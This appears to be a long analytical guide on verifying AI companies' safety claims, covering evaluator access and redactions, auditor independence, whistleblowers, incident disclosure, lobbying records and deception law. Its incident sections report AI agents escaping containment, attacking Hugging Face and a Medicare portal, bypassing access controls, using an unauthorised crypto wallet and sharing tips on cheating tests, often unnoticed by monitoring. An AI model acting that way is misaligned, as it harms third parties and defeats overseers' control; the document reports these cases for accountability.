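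In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. This problem does not depend on any company's carelessness, and it is a strong objection to treating an adequacy review as a certificate. It applies much less to compliance reviews, which check ordinary facts such as the date of a test or the signature on an approval.

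### METR staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, five days before METR published that review, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) on the French site Clubic, but it can require redactions.

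In its announcement, Anthropic says it can't publicly share commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing power and training, or information that could help malicious actors. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had a high level of access, described how redaction worked in practice. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing information.

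METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are.

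Commercial redactions are the harder of the two kinds to police. The assessment examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and almost any good evidence on that would also interest a competitor. Anthropic may be sincere in giving this reason, but it could justify redacting nearly everything that matters, and Anthropic decides when it applies. It would be fairer to let a third party, such as a government institute, rule on redactions that the evaluator disputes.

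The deeper access still let auditors reach findings that outsiders could not have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but said that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report also differed in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would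 have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic has used a doubling of the rate of AI progress as a danger threshold. The public sentence was not false, since it was consistent with the company's best estimate, but it made a close call look settled. Finding and reporting a gap like this requires someone who has read both versions and is free to describe how they differ.

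### How independent is the evaluator?

When the evidence stays secret, the public has to rely on the evaluator's judgement. Payment is the most familiar source of bias. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors want to keep large clients, and that a small firm may depend on one client for much of its income. A reviewer that also sells the company consulting or testing has a further reason to be lenient.

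METR is more financially independent than most auditors. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an Anthropic speaker described it as an independent nonprofit with "no financial relationship" to Anthropic. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need fees from the companies it reviews.

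Auditors need a company's permission to work inside it, and METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. None of the four could block the final report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But each could withdraw without this being announced, at any point before it approved the release of its information. METR set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

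METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships, and stands by its conclusions. There is no reason to doubt that, but letting companies withdraw silently is a serious flaw. If one of five companies would have failed but quietly withdrew, readers would see four acceptable results and assume that only four companies took part. An evaluator can easily fix this by publishing the list of participants on the first day.

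Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators who use Anthropic's desks and equipment depend on it operationally to some degree, although it is hard to see how they could otherwise get an employee's view. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anyone checking the independence of a commercial firm like Accenture should ask who pays for the evaluation and what other business the firm does with Anthropic.

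Some reviews are not independent. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists in its contents a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it should not count as outside confirmation.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state required certain plants to commission an outside audit of their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as companies do for financial audits.

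The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator over two years and divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The control group carried on as before. For the other group, they changed several things at once:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not withhold payment over a bad result.
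3. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. These visits were called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while back-checks put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were writing down whatever would pass.

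Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they were more truthful at the plants where the new rules applied. The difference therefore came from the incentives rather than from selecting more honest auditors. Emissions at the plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

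The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The plants also had a regulator that could punish serious violations, so they had a reason to respond to accurate readings. An accurate audit of an AI company will have less effect if nobody acts on its findings.

### Who should pick and pay AI auditors?

Like the control group, AI companies still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and says the signatories pledged to "partner with" independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording leaves the choice of partner to the company.

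Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before joining a company they have audited or auditing one they have worked for. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies, and for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body would have government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

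A body modelled closely on the PCAOB would reproduce only part of what worked in Gujarat. The PCAOB inspects auditors' work, which resembles back-checking, but American listed companies choose and pay their auditors. To copy the experiment, an AI standards body would also have to assign the auditors and collect the fees.

Each company could pay a fixed levy, based for instance on the computing power it uses for training, and the body would pay the auditors from the pooled levies. Assigning auditors is harder than collecting the fees because few organisations have the expertise, but it could work even with a short list. If five accredited auditors drew lots for five companies each year, an auditor would have only a one-in-five chance of getting the same company again, so it would gain little by pleasing that company. The body would have to exclude any auditor with a conflict of interest before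 the draw.

Back-checks need not be expensive either. If an auditor wrongly passes a company on three of 30 controls, a second team that rechecks six of the 30 at random has an even chance of catching at least one false pass. An auditor that could lose its accreditation would be taking a large risk for a client it may never see again.

A second team can recheck less of an AI safety review than in Gujarat, where anyone with the right instrument could measure a chimney again. No instrument can measure the true probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, so two honest reviewers may disagree about it and neither can be proved wrong. But they should agree on whether a test finished before a release, which version of the model it covered and how many of 16 people answered a survey question. A standards body could therefore start by rechecking the factual parts of a review, and publish the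 judgements about risk including any disagreements between reviewers.

Who runs the body matters as much as its rules. If the AI companies set it up themselves, appoint its board and can cut its budget, it will depend on them as an auditor depends on a client. The body would be much harder for the companies to control if it were funded by a levy they couldn't withdraw, gave them only a minority of board seats, published a record of every assignment, and had to announce when a company left in the middle of an audit.

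## What insiders, incidents and lobbying reveal

Auditors see only what a company agrees to show them. Outsiders can sometimes learn more from employees, accidents and lobbying records, because the company can't fully control these sources.

### Exit agreements that bought silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that anyone who refused could lose their vested equity (the stake they had already earned), which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April, refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

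Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents he had signed that allowed OpenAI to take it back. His signature made his denial harder to accept, though it doesn't prove he had read the clause. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

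While those terms applied, a lack of complaints from former staff was no evidence that OpenAI took safety seriously. The exit agreement is much better evidence because it is a standard document that many people have, and reading it shows what it forbids without anyone having to interpret how former staff feel. A checker can ask any AI company to publish its current template, then ask recent leavers whether they signed the same text.

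### Working with an insider's account

A checker should advise an insider to see a lawyer before handing anything over. The checker should then separate what the person saw from what they concluded. Records can confirm or refute "The model went live on 3 March without a sign-off", but not "management doesn't care about safety". A dated email is stronger evidence than someone's memory of it, and a second source adds little if they heard the story from the first.

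Reuters (2026) handled unnamed sources well in its August 2026 report on OpenAI's search for incidents involving its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Three sources said that OpenAI and outside experts were examining logs from earlier in the year. Reuters said it could not establish how many incidents they had found, or when and how these had happened. OpenAI's later disclosures supported the sources' central claim.

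Claims in collections of insider material need to be traced to their original sources. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes a collection that two nonprofit watchdogs compiled about OpenAI's governance, leadership and safety culture. Such a collection makes sources easier to find, but five articles in it may all depend on the same former employee.

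### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported both sides of the dispute for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said it fired the three for a "breach of trust", and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It gave no further details.

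The researchers said OpenAI had put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no other explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep it possible to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

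The letter also said OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. It urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

It may be true both that the researchers broke a confidentiality rule and that OpenAI enforced it more harshly because of what they were sharing or with whom. To find out, an investigator would need the written rules on what staff could tell METR, the messages themselves, and evidence of how OpenAI treated similar breaches unrelated to safety. METR could also say whether it received anything outside its agreed terms. OpenAI may have a fair privacy reason to withhold personnel files from the public, but it could show them to an arbitrator both sides accept. Without that evidence, the charge of retaliation belongs under "unknown".

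#### What OpenAI had promised its staff

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated nine months before the dismissals, bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. It also says employees may report concerns to an outside authority without telling the company first, but the authorities it describes are all public bodies, such as regulators, law enforcement and Congress. METR is a private nonprofit, and the policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct.

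Another clause may help the researchers, because it forbids retaliation for "participating in an investigation" and METR's task was to investigate the Hugging Face attack. But the policy doesn't define "investigation", and the surrounding text mostly concerns internal ones. Whether OpenAI broke its promise may therefore depend on what it had authorised Korbak to say, which neither side has published.

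The policy also treats two kinds of complaint differently. An intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, which an investigator examines by gathering documents and interviewing those involved. The policy lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of an AI safety concern, for which the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The policy says this is not a formal investigation. An employee who suspects that a required test didn't take place, but can't show that anyone skipped it on purpose, may get only this weaker process.

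### California's whistleblower protections

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, gives some employees protection that a company can't withdraw. Developers may not use contracts or policies to stop these employees from reporting certain dangers, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send each person who uses it a monthly update.

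California's special protection for whistleblowers has serious gaps. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees must report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the problem. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

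The three OpenAI researchers probably had jobs that the special protection covers, but METR isn't on the list of recipients. The protection doesn't cover contractors at all, even if they are best placed to notice a fault. Other California law protects employees generally when they report a suspected breach of the law to the government, but breaking a voluntary promise is often legal. An insider who knows that a company has quietly abandoned a pledge may therefore have less protection than one who knows of a crime.

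OpenAI's policy notes that EU law may also protect staff in Europe who go to the press or a civil society group, but only in limited circumstances, for example if the company and the authorities have failed to act in time. Two colleagues with the same information may therefore face very different risks depending on which office they work in, so a checker should not expect them to be equally frank.

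### Why a resignation alone says little

People leave AI companies over safety, but also for better pay, to start their own businesses or because they are tired. Suppose 10% of safety researchers leave a careful company each year and 15% leave a careless one. If an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be either, hearing that one researcher has left should raise their estimate of the chance that it is careless only from 50% to 60% (0.15 ÷ (0.10 + 0.15)). If the researcher also produced a document ten times as likely to exist at a careless company, the figure would rise to about 94%.

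Fortune (2024) reported a string of departures from OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and Kokotajlo described a slow and steady exodus of safety researchers. But co-founder John Schulman said that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving. He may have been tactful, but a checker who counts his departure as a protest ignores his explanation. Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" is hard to test. His statement that his team had struggled for computing power is more useful, because a checker can compare it with the company's budgets.

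Some resignations reflect concerns about the whole industry rather than one company. WDBO reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026 over concerns that Anthropic and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. That may be a good reason to leave the industry, but it doesn't identify a promise that Anthropic broke. Staff who stay may be waiting for their shares to vest, so low turnover doesn't prove that they are satisfied.

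### Incidents as unplanned tests

An incident can test a safeguard under conditions nobody planned. Before treating an incident as a test, a checker should find out whether the company had promised the safeguard for that system, whether the safeguard was running at the time, and who noticed the failure.

The second question often changes the conclusion. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards during the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's models were also running without the safety monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three companies' systems. These incidents therefore can't show that the public safeguards fail, but they do show that the companies' containment failed and that safety results for a public product may not apply to the same model inside the company.

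OpenAI's own monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an OpenAI security engineer said in a talk that staff learned their models had broken out a second time only when Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked. A company that learns of its failures from the victim is less able to limit the damage.

The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI had crossed its own "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a plain reading of the framework suggested it had, since the models had chained together several previously unknown security flaws. But the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", which leaves room for dispute. OpenAI did not directly answer Fortune's question.

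#### Anthropic's missing filters

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, its filters that block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the problem.

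Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out the people the filters are meant to stop. When the gap began, Anthropic's policy allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. Anthropic seems not to have met that condition, because the users were poorly vetted and logs were missing.

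To look for harm, Anthropic had a Claude model search every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises.
- Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random.

They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

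That is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming. Anthropic admits that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor, and their requests would have looked like part of the exercise. If the 30 came from those 378 conversations and were all harmless, up to 34 of the 378 could still have been harmful, at 95% confidence. Reading the other 348 would have been little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

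In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low while the filters were still off, and did not consider the feedback platforms at all. The company now says the risk at that time was low, and that the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems remain unknown. This correction is separate from Anthropic's decision to raise its rating for misaligned behaviour from very low to low, which received more press coverage.

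The filter failure looks like an honest mistake, and Anthropic reported it in unflattering detail. A checker should still examine what the company said about its biological safeguards between April and 14 August. If it kept presenting the filters as covering everyone after finding that they didn't, that would be safety washing.

#### OpenAI's published incidents

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The agent questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but went ahead. The automated grader then marked some of its answers correct, so training could have rewarded the behaviour. Another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that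 testers hadn't given it and used it to make a payment.

OpenAI said it had since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. These are new promises, and an incident tests them only if it took place after the changes. One that took place in June tests the old controls, even if OpenAI publishes it in December.

The list exists partly because outsiders found what OpenAI had left out. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had apparently made to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, from mid-May. The agents used the site to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had known about the case for weeks but said it had not disclosed it because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.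 The company also said it was past time to define standards for sharing such incidents. It released the first reports under its new disclosure framework in mid-September, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

The company had a point about the missing standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a nearly abandoned wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into any category in the EU's code for AI developers. But the lack of a duty to report is no reason to expect silence, and the similarity to earlier incidents was itself important because a recurring fault is worse than one that happens once.

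Records kept by other people, such as wiki edit histories and website server logs, are the best way to check a company's list. Fortune (2026) described a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that showed agents requesting a single news address tens of thousands of times. The requests contained a user's access key, which anyone could read. A checker who finds such traces should save them at once, tell the site's owner, and remove any keys or personal data before publishing.

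### From event to discovery to notice

Most incidents involve a delay before discovery, which tests the company's monitoring, and a further delay before the company notifies the people affected, which tests its willingness to tell them.

An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which a minister released at a senator's request. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

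| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days, to the agency |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 67 to 96 days | About two to six weeks, to the public |
| Anthropic's missing filters | About 11 months from the start of the gap | About four months after the gap closed, to the public |

For Medicare, the 54 days are a maximum and the 29 a minimum because OpenAI may have found the breach before recording it, but the total of 83 days is certain. Ranking the companies by the last column would be unfair because it mixes private notice with publication.

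The first Medicare delay is easier to excuse than the second, because searching billions of runs takes time. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, but the agent had read internal files and written a test file to the server. Services Australia later confirmed that the vulnerability still existed, so OpenAI had left the agency unaware of an open security hole for at least four weeks. Even a short preliminary warning would have let the agency protect the server and preserve its logs. By comparison, the EU code requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it.

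The government also added delays. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI's email. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's criticism of OpenAI. He was right about the company, but the nine days after its email are not evidence against OpenAI.

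### Why the more open company can look worse

The number of incidents a company publishes depends on three things:

published incidents = incidents that happened × share the company found × share it published

Suppose one company has 100 incidents, finds 80% of them and publishes all that it finds. Another has 300, finds 20% and publishes half of those. The first company's list has 80 entries and the second's has 30, although the second had three times as many incidents. Ranking companies higher for publishing fewer incidents would therefore reward poor monitoring and secrecy.

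Public incident databases can make companies that disclose risks look worse than those that don't. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry for Anthropic's own August risk report, titled *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). A company that didn't publish a report like this would have avoided the entry. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR says it can't rule out much more severe cases that companies failed to report or never noticed.

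If outsiders have also searched for incidents, a checker can estimate how many are missing from a company's list. Suppose a company publishes 20 incidents, researchers working from other people's server logs find 12, and six appear on both lists. The company's list includes half of the incidents the researchers found, so the best estimate is that its 20 incidents are half of a total of 40. Biologists use the same method to count fish. The two searches must be independent, so incidents that the company published only because the researchers had exposed them should not count as overlap. The estimate will be too low if some incidents leave no trace that either side could find.

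A company deserves credit for disclosing its mistakes, but how much depends on what it left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi was moderately reassured by the August report because he had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. His reassurance depended on the company not hiding worse ones. Anthropic completely redacted one incident, even though the Claude model it had asked to review the report described that incident as among the most informative about alignment.

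Repeated failures reveal more than a raw count of incidents. METR's 2025 pilot had already led Anthropic to correct a claim about training pressure on its models' chain of thought. The August report disclosed that this reasoning had been exposed to the scoring process in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 0.2% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all such leaks were removed before it found more. Its disclosure was commendable, but a checker should give little weight to its next assurance of a fix until somebody has tested it.

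### Comparing statements with lobbying

AI companies often say they support regulation. A checker can test this by looking at what they asked legislators to do about particular bills. The main public records each cover different parts of those requests.

| Record | What it shows | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| US federal lobbying reports | Quarterly spending, and the bills a company discussed | Whether the company supported or opposed them |
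| California committee analyses | Organisations that registered support or opposition | Private requests for changes |
| Consultation responses and letters | The company's arguments in its own words | Meetings and telephone calls |
| Election spending reports | Donors to candidates and political action committees | Donors to some nonprofits, and the donors' reasons |

A large lobbying budget is not evidence of hostility to regulation, since a company could have spent the money supporting a strict bill. Its letters are a better guide to its position. Its trade associations are also worth checking, because a company can welcome a bill in public while its association tries to defeat it.

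#### How InfluenceMap scores companies

InfluenceMap, a think tank based in London, has developed a method for comparing companies' climate lobbying with their public positions. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Researchers draw up a grid with policy questions along one side, such as support for a carbon tax, and types of source along the other, such as company websites, executives' speeches and consultation responses.
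2. They score each piece of evidence from −2 for opposition to +2 for strong support. The benchmark is an outside standard, such as climate science or a government's proposal, so a company can't choose its own test.
3. They combine the results into a weighted average from 0 to 100.
4. They score the company's trade associations in the same way and include them according to the strength of the company's ties. The combined result becomes a letter grade.
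5. A separate figure measures how actively the company engages with policy, so that readers can distinguish a silent company from one that lobbies hard.

The method's main advantage is that it records a company's statements alongside its requests to legislators and lets readers look up the evidence behind each score. As with other scorecards, the results depend heavily on the scorers' judgement, and scorers can't assess private conversations that left no record.

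#### OpenAI and SB 53

A small version of this exercise compares OpenAI's general statements with its position on SB 53. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that he would create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. That is strong support for regulation, so it scores +2, or 100 on the 0–100 scale.

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before California's legislature, OpenAI wrote to the governor. It recommended treating developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter didn't name SB 53, but its proposal would have weakened a law like it, so −1 is a reasonable score. After the governor signed the bill in September, OpenAI welcomed the law's path towards alignment with federal rules, which scores +1.

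On the 0–100 scale, the letter scores 25 and the other item scores 75, an average of 50. If the letter counts double, because OpenAI sent it while the bill could still change, the average falls to 42. A more sympathetic scorer might rate the letter as neutral (50), which would raise the equally weighted average to 63. All three averages are well below the 100 for Altman's 2023 statement.

But that comparison uses a statement more than two years older than the letter. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies could release AI systems would be "disastrous". If that statement scores −2, his two statements average 50, and the gap between what he said and what OpenAI requested largely disappears. OpenAI's public position had changed, so critics who quote only the 2023 testimony are comparing its lobbying with a view it no longer held. They can fairly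 criticise the change, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI said one thing in public and another in private.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that launched in 2025 with over $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, another bill on advanced AI. Brockman gave the money personally, so a checker should record it alongside the company's score but not count it in the score. The donation is still relevant to whether the company's leadership wants binding rules.

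Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote. According to Zvi, Anthropic cited the endorsement and its opposition to federal pre-emption (a national law that overrides state laws) in its August 2026 report as benefits of its presence in the industry. The endorsement would score +2, but it required relatively little sacrifice, because Anthropic already published a safety framework and the law would make its rivals do so too.

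#### When opposing a bill is consistent with wanting regulation

A company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose a badly drafted bill. The bill might define its terms so loosely that nobody could comply, duplicate another law, or require companies to publish dangerous information. Treating every objection as hypocrisy would leave companies no honest way to point out such faults.

This reply is convincing if the company identified the faulty clause, offered wording that kept the protection, and supported the bill once legislators had fixed it. It is much weaker if the company's proposed alternative would not be binding. OpenAI's letter partly meets these conditions. OpenAI raised a specific concern about overlapping rules, and one of the two substitutes it offered, the EU code, contains real obligations. The other, an agreement with a federal agency, was voluntary, so it could have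 replaced a legal duty with another promise.

California's final text allowed companies to meet its incident-reporting duty by following equivalent federal rules, if the state approved them. OpenAI therefore did not contradict its earlier concern when it welcomed the signed law. But this support came too late to help the bill pass, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI had wanted the law.

One bill is too little to judge a company by, so a checker should list every major AI bill on which the company took a position, and when. A company that objects to the drafting of one bill deserves the benefit of the doubt. But if it has called six bills fatally flawed and supported none while its passage was still in doubt, its general statements in favour of regulation deserve no credit.

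## When a false safety claim breaks the law

Breaking a voluntary promise is usually legal, but two kinds of law can apply. Deception law is decades old, covers almost every business, and lets officials sue a company that misleads customers, investors or the public. A few newer laws require large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that breaks its own rules may owe a penalty even if it misled nobody.

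### What makes a safety claim deceptive

The usual American test comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Most states have similar consumer laws.

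Courts excuse puffery, which is praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. Many safety statements are puffery. The table gives invented examples of four kinds of claim.

| Claim | Kind | What could make it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | Puffery | Almost nothing |
| "Our testing is adequate" | Opinion | The company did not believe it, or left out facts that undercut it |
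| "We monitor every test session" | Fact | Logs that show unmonitored sessions |
| "We will not release a model without safeguards" | Promise | The company never meant to keep it, or kept repeating it after dropping it |

A broken promise is therefore not necessarily deceptive. If a company made a promise sincerely and later withdrew it publicly, anyone bringing a deception case would have to show that the company had made the promise sound firmer than it was.

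Materiality is easy to show for some safety claims and hard for others. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager cares whether it is safe for teenagers. Someone who pays for the same chatbot to draft emails may never have thought about how the company isolates its unreleased models. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material, but a company can still argue that its customers didn't rely on them.

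The first American cases about AI claims mostly concerned exaggerated abilities. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, settled two cases of "AI washing". Delphia, an investment adviser, had told clients that its AI used their personal data to choose investments, but it had not built such a system. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

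Two FTC cases from late 2024 are closer to safety washing. The agency alleged that Evolv had overstated how reliably its AI scanners detected weapons at schools. It also alleged that IntelliVision had advertised its facial-recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without evidence for the claim. Both companies settled without paying a fine. In all four cases, investigators could compare a specific claim with the product.

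### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have since brought much larger cases. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable and alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous.

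At least eight states had followed by mid-October, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Seven of them, including Arizona, Idaho and Kansas, filed separate suits on 14 October under their consumer-protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

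OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The suits also mention "rogue" agents, and OpenAI said its review had found nothing close to the July attack on Hugging Face. All the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media says some of the new protections don't work as intended.

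The claim about testing comes closest to safety washing, but the word "adequate" makes it hard to challenge, because OpenAI can say that it sincerely considered its tests adequate. The states will need either a more specific statement that was untrue or internal records showing that staff knew the tests fell short.

#### California's case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's public-nuisance law and its unfair-competition law, which covers deceptive business practices.

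This complaint identifies more testable claims than the October suits, at least as the Associated Press describes them. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental sessions under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. Both allegations should be checkable against monitoring logs and the policies.

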